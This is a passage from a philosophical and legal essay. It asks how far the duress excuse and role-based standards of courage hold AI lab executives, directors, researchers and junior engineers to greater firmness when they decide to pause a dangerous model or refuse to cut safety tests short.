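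If Erdemović's story was true, he faced almost certain death, so under that last limit a German court could not have denied him the excuse just because he was a soldier. It could still have denied it because he killed so many people.

These exceptions would not matter for an executive worried about market share, because section 35 protects only life, limb and liberty. But Hefendehl's conditions are useful outside court, because they explain why a job can raise the standard and they limit the higher standard to the dangers that normally come with the job. For example, a soldier whom a loan shark frightens into signing a false insurance form need not be firmer than Toscano was.

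### Gardner's argument from roles

Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, reaches a similar view from a theory about what excuses do. An excuse shows that a wrong act does not reflect badly on the person who did it. Gardner rejects some philosophers' view that it does this by showing that the act was out of character, because a single cowardly act already shows the beginnings of cowardice. To have an excuse, a person must show that her act was wrong but not cowardly, because she was as brave as others had a right to expect.

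Gardner thinks the courage others may expect of a person does not depend on how brave that person was capable of being. He imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is reaching for a gun, panics and kills her. The soldier might plead that somebody so inexperienced could not have stayed calmer. But Gardner thinks a person's capacity for courage at any moment is simply the courage they have at that moment, so everybody would meet a standard set by capacity.

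This seems too strong, since people who give way could often have held out if they had stopped to think for a minute or phoned a friend. But Gardner's conclusion still holds without it. The soldier's excuse depends on how level-headed someone in his post should be, because coping with threats is a soldier's work. We may expect less of a recruit than of his sergeant, since a soldier's role changes with rank and training. A mountaineer who cuts the rope to save himself is likewise held to the dependability that climbers owe one another.

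The theory is harder to apply to a chief executive, because people disagree about what makes one fit for the job. By the usual standards of business, a good chief executive beats her rivals, and one who gives up a lead looks unfit. Gardner recognises that some roles have no particular standard of courage, and that others, such as robber, have standards that the law should not support. He also thinks the law can set a standard where a role leaves it open, as it has set how honest company directors must be. No law has yet set how firm the head of an AI lab must be, so we have to work that out from the reasons for expecting more firmness of anyone.

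A record of bravery is not a reason to require more firmness of someone. A firefighter who once went further into a burning building than duty required is not obliged to do so again. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands, for instance, does not justify holding its leaders to a higher standard than Google's.

### What could raise the standard

Five features of these jobs might justify expecting more firmness: the person agreed to take the role, had training for it, has power over other people's safety, has the public's trust, and is highly paid. These features apply to the four groups in AI companies to different degrees.

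| Ground | Chief executives | Senior researchers | Junior engineers | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the role | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak | Strong |
| Training | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
| Power over others' safety | Strong | Depends on the post | Weak | Strong, but shared |
| Public trust | Strong if they asked for it | Strong for heads of safety | None | Strong for those appointed to protect the public |
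| Pay | None | None | None | None |

Consent makes a higher standard fairer, because people who dislike the terms can stay away. Chief executives knew they would have rivals and might fall behind. Directors accept a post that includes overruling executives when necessary, and they can usually resign at short notice. Many senior researchers also knew what they were joining, but a junior engineer who agreed to keep a company's servers running agreed to much less. A junior engineer who joined Anthropic because of its pledge to pause is a little like the mountain guide whose clients misled him.

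Training currently gives little reason to expect more firmness from AI lab leaders. Firefighters practise in smoke until they can work in it, whereas nobody trains a chief executive to hold back a finished model while customers leave. Senior researchers may understand the danger better than anyone, but that doesn't mean they can stand up to a chief executive, and directors may know a lot about accounts but very little about the danger or about resisting a chief executive. An executive who has been through several releases has at least had some practice. Lack of training excuses a junior engineer more than a chief executive, who could have her company rehearse a pause, as offices hold fire drills.

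Power over other people's safety seems to be the most important reason to expect more firmness, but on its own it may add nothing to what the size of the danger already requires. Suppose gas is leaking at a chemical plant, and whoever closes the valve will burn her hands. A visitor and the plant's safety operator are standing beside it. They have the same power to save the town, and the danger already requires a good deal from each of them. We still expect more of the operator because she took the job of closing the valve and the town has relied on her to do it.

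So power raises the standard further when a person has accepted the power and others depend on her using it well. This applies to chief executives, who can delay a model, and also to directors, though each has only one vote.

Senior researchers can have more power than their titles suggest. Cassese discusses a 1921 German case about the *Llandovery Castle*, a ship torpedoed by a German submarine. Two of the submarine's crew had helped kill survivors in lifeboats, and the defence suggested that their commander, Patzig, would have enforced his orders with a weapon. The court replied that he would have had to give up if his subordinates had refused, because he was trying to hide the sinking and needed their help. A company that needs its head of safety testing to approve a model similarly depends on that person's cooperation, though the setting is far more innocent. A junior engineer whom the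 company could replace within days doesn't have this power alone.

The case for expecting more firmness from people the public trusts is strongest when they asked for that trust. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the final stage of building very capable AI might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was similar, and Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. These leaders foresaw the pressure and offered their restraint as a reason to let them continue, so they can't fairly ask for the allowance we would make for someone taken by surprise.

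A promise can bind lab leaders even if, as they might argue, few people believed it and so few relied on it. A babysitter who promises to stay until midnight should stay even if the parents had their doubts. And a company that recruited staff and reassured officials by promising to pause keeps some of those advantages after it drops the promise.

Directors appointed by a foundation or trust to protect the public have also accepted a position of trust, even if they never said so publicly. A head of safety has done so to a lesser extent, because her reports give outsiders confidence. People outside the company don't place their trust in individual junior engineers.

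High pay is not a reason to expect more firmness. We expect more from soldiers, many of whom earn little, than from highly paid actors. Extra pay for dangerous work is sometimes evidence that a worker agreed to the danger, but AI companies pay people to build good models, and their shares mostly reward them for continuing. A person with savings would sacrifice less by losing the job, but that doesn't raise the standard for everyone on the same salary.

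### Objections to the comparison with firefighters

The main legal objection is that no public body gave AI executives a duty to protect anyone, whereas a city gives its firefighters that duty when it appoints them. This would probably defeat a claim that executives have a special legal relationship under section 35. The objection is less decisive morally, because people can take on such duties without being appointed. If a man on a beach tells the other parents that he will watch their children in the water, they may relax, and he must then put up with more cold and inconvenience than a stranger would have to. Executives who told the public that they would stop if necessary have done something similar, but the objection is stronger for an executive who made no such promise.

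Executives also owe duties to investors and staff. These duties can affect whether delaying a model is right, which is a question of justification. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, may put safety ahead of profit. If the delay is right, the duties do not excuse an executive who loses her nerve, just as having children who depend on her does not excuse a firefighter who waits in the truck.

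A better objection is that firefighters have help. They go in with a crew and breathing equipment, under a commander who can order them out, and their families usually receive a pension if they die. A chief executive who pauses may anger her investors and find that no other company has joined her. It is reasonable to ask less of people who have less support, but we already ask much less of executives, since nobody expects them to risk their lives. They can also arrange some support themselves, for example by telling investors before they invest that the company may have to pause.

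If one cares about results, the objection that worries me most is that a high standard may drive conscientious people away from the job. Suppose two people could run an AI company, but only one would be ashamed to give in to pressure. If critics condemn every failure harshly, only that person has a new reason to refuse the job.

<br>

Fire brigades still find recruits, probably because their standard is demanding but clear. A recruit knows that she must enter a smoke-filled building but need not enter one that is about to collapse. AI companies could have equally specific rules, such as never shortening a safety test because a rival has released a model.

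Critics can also be forgiving when someone fails. Cassese suggested that judges consider whether a defendant confessed at the earliest opportunity, because silence might mean he had been willing all along. A chief executive who cuts a test short and tells outside evaluators the next day deserves gentler treatment than one whose staff reveal it a year later.

### Who has to be firmer

Consent, power and public trust together justify a higher standard for chief executives, especially founders who promised restraint. Such a leader should be ready to lose her company's lead, and if necessary her job, before she releases a model that she believes is too dangerous. Where the danger is small, an ordinary person might have a partial excuse for giving in to save a company she had spent ten years building. The founder has a weaker excuse because she said in advance that she would accept that loss.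 But if someone threatens her children, she need show no more firmness than any other parent.

Directors should be ready to lose their seats, their fees and the executives' goodwill. This applies most clearly to directors whom a trust or foundation chose to protect the public. Other directors have promised less, but they still accepted a job that includes saying no.

The standard for senior researchers depends on their position. A head of safety should refuse to sign a report she thinks is false, even if she would lose her job for it. If she signs, we may judge her more harshly than we would a colleague who only heard about the report. But her seniority alone does not oblige her to resign over the company's general direction.

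A junior engineer is more like the neighbour outside the burning house. She should do what we would expect of any decent person, such as telling somebody what she has seen. If she keeps quiet to avoid losing her visa, we shouldn't blame her more than anyone else facing the same loss just because she works at an AI lab.
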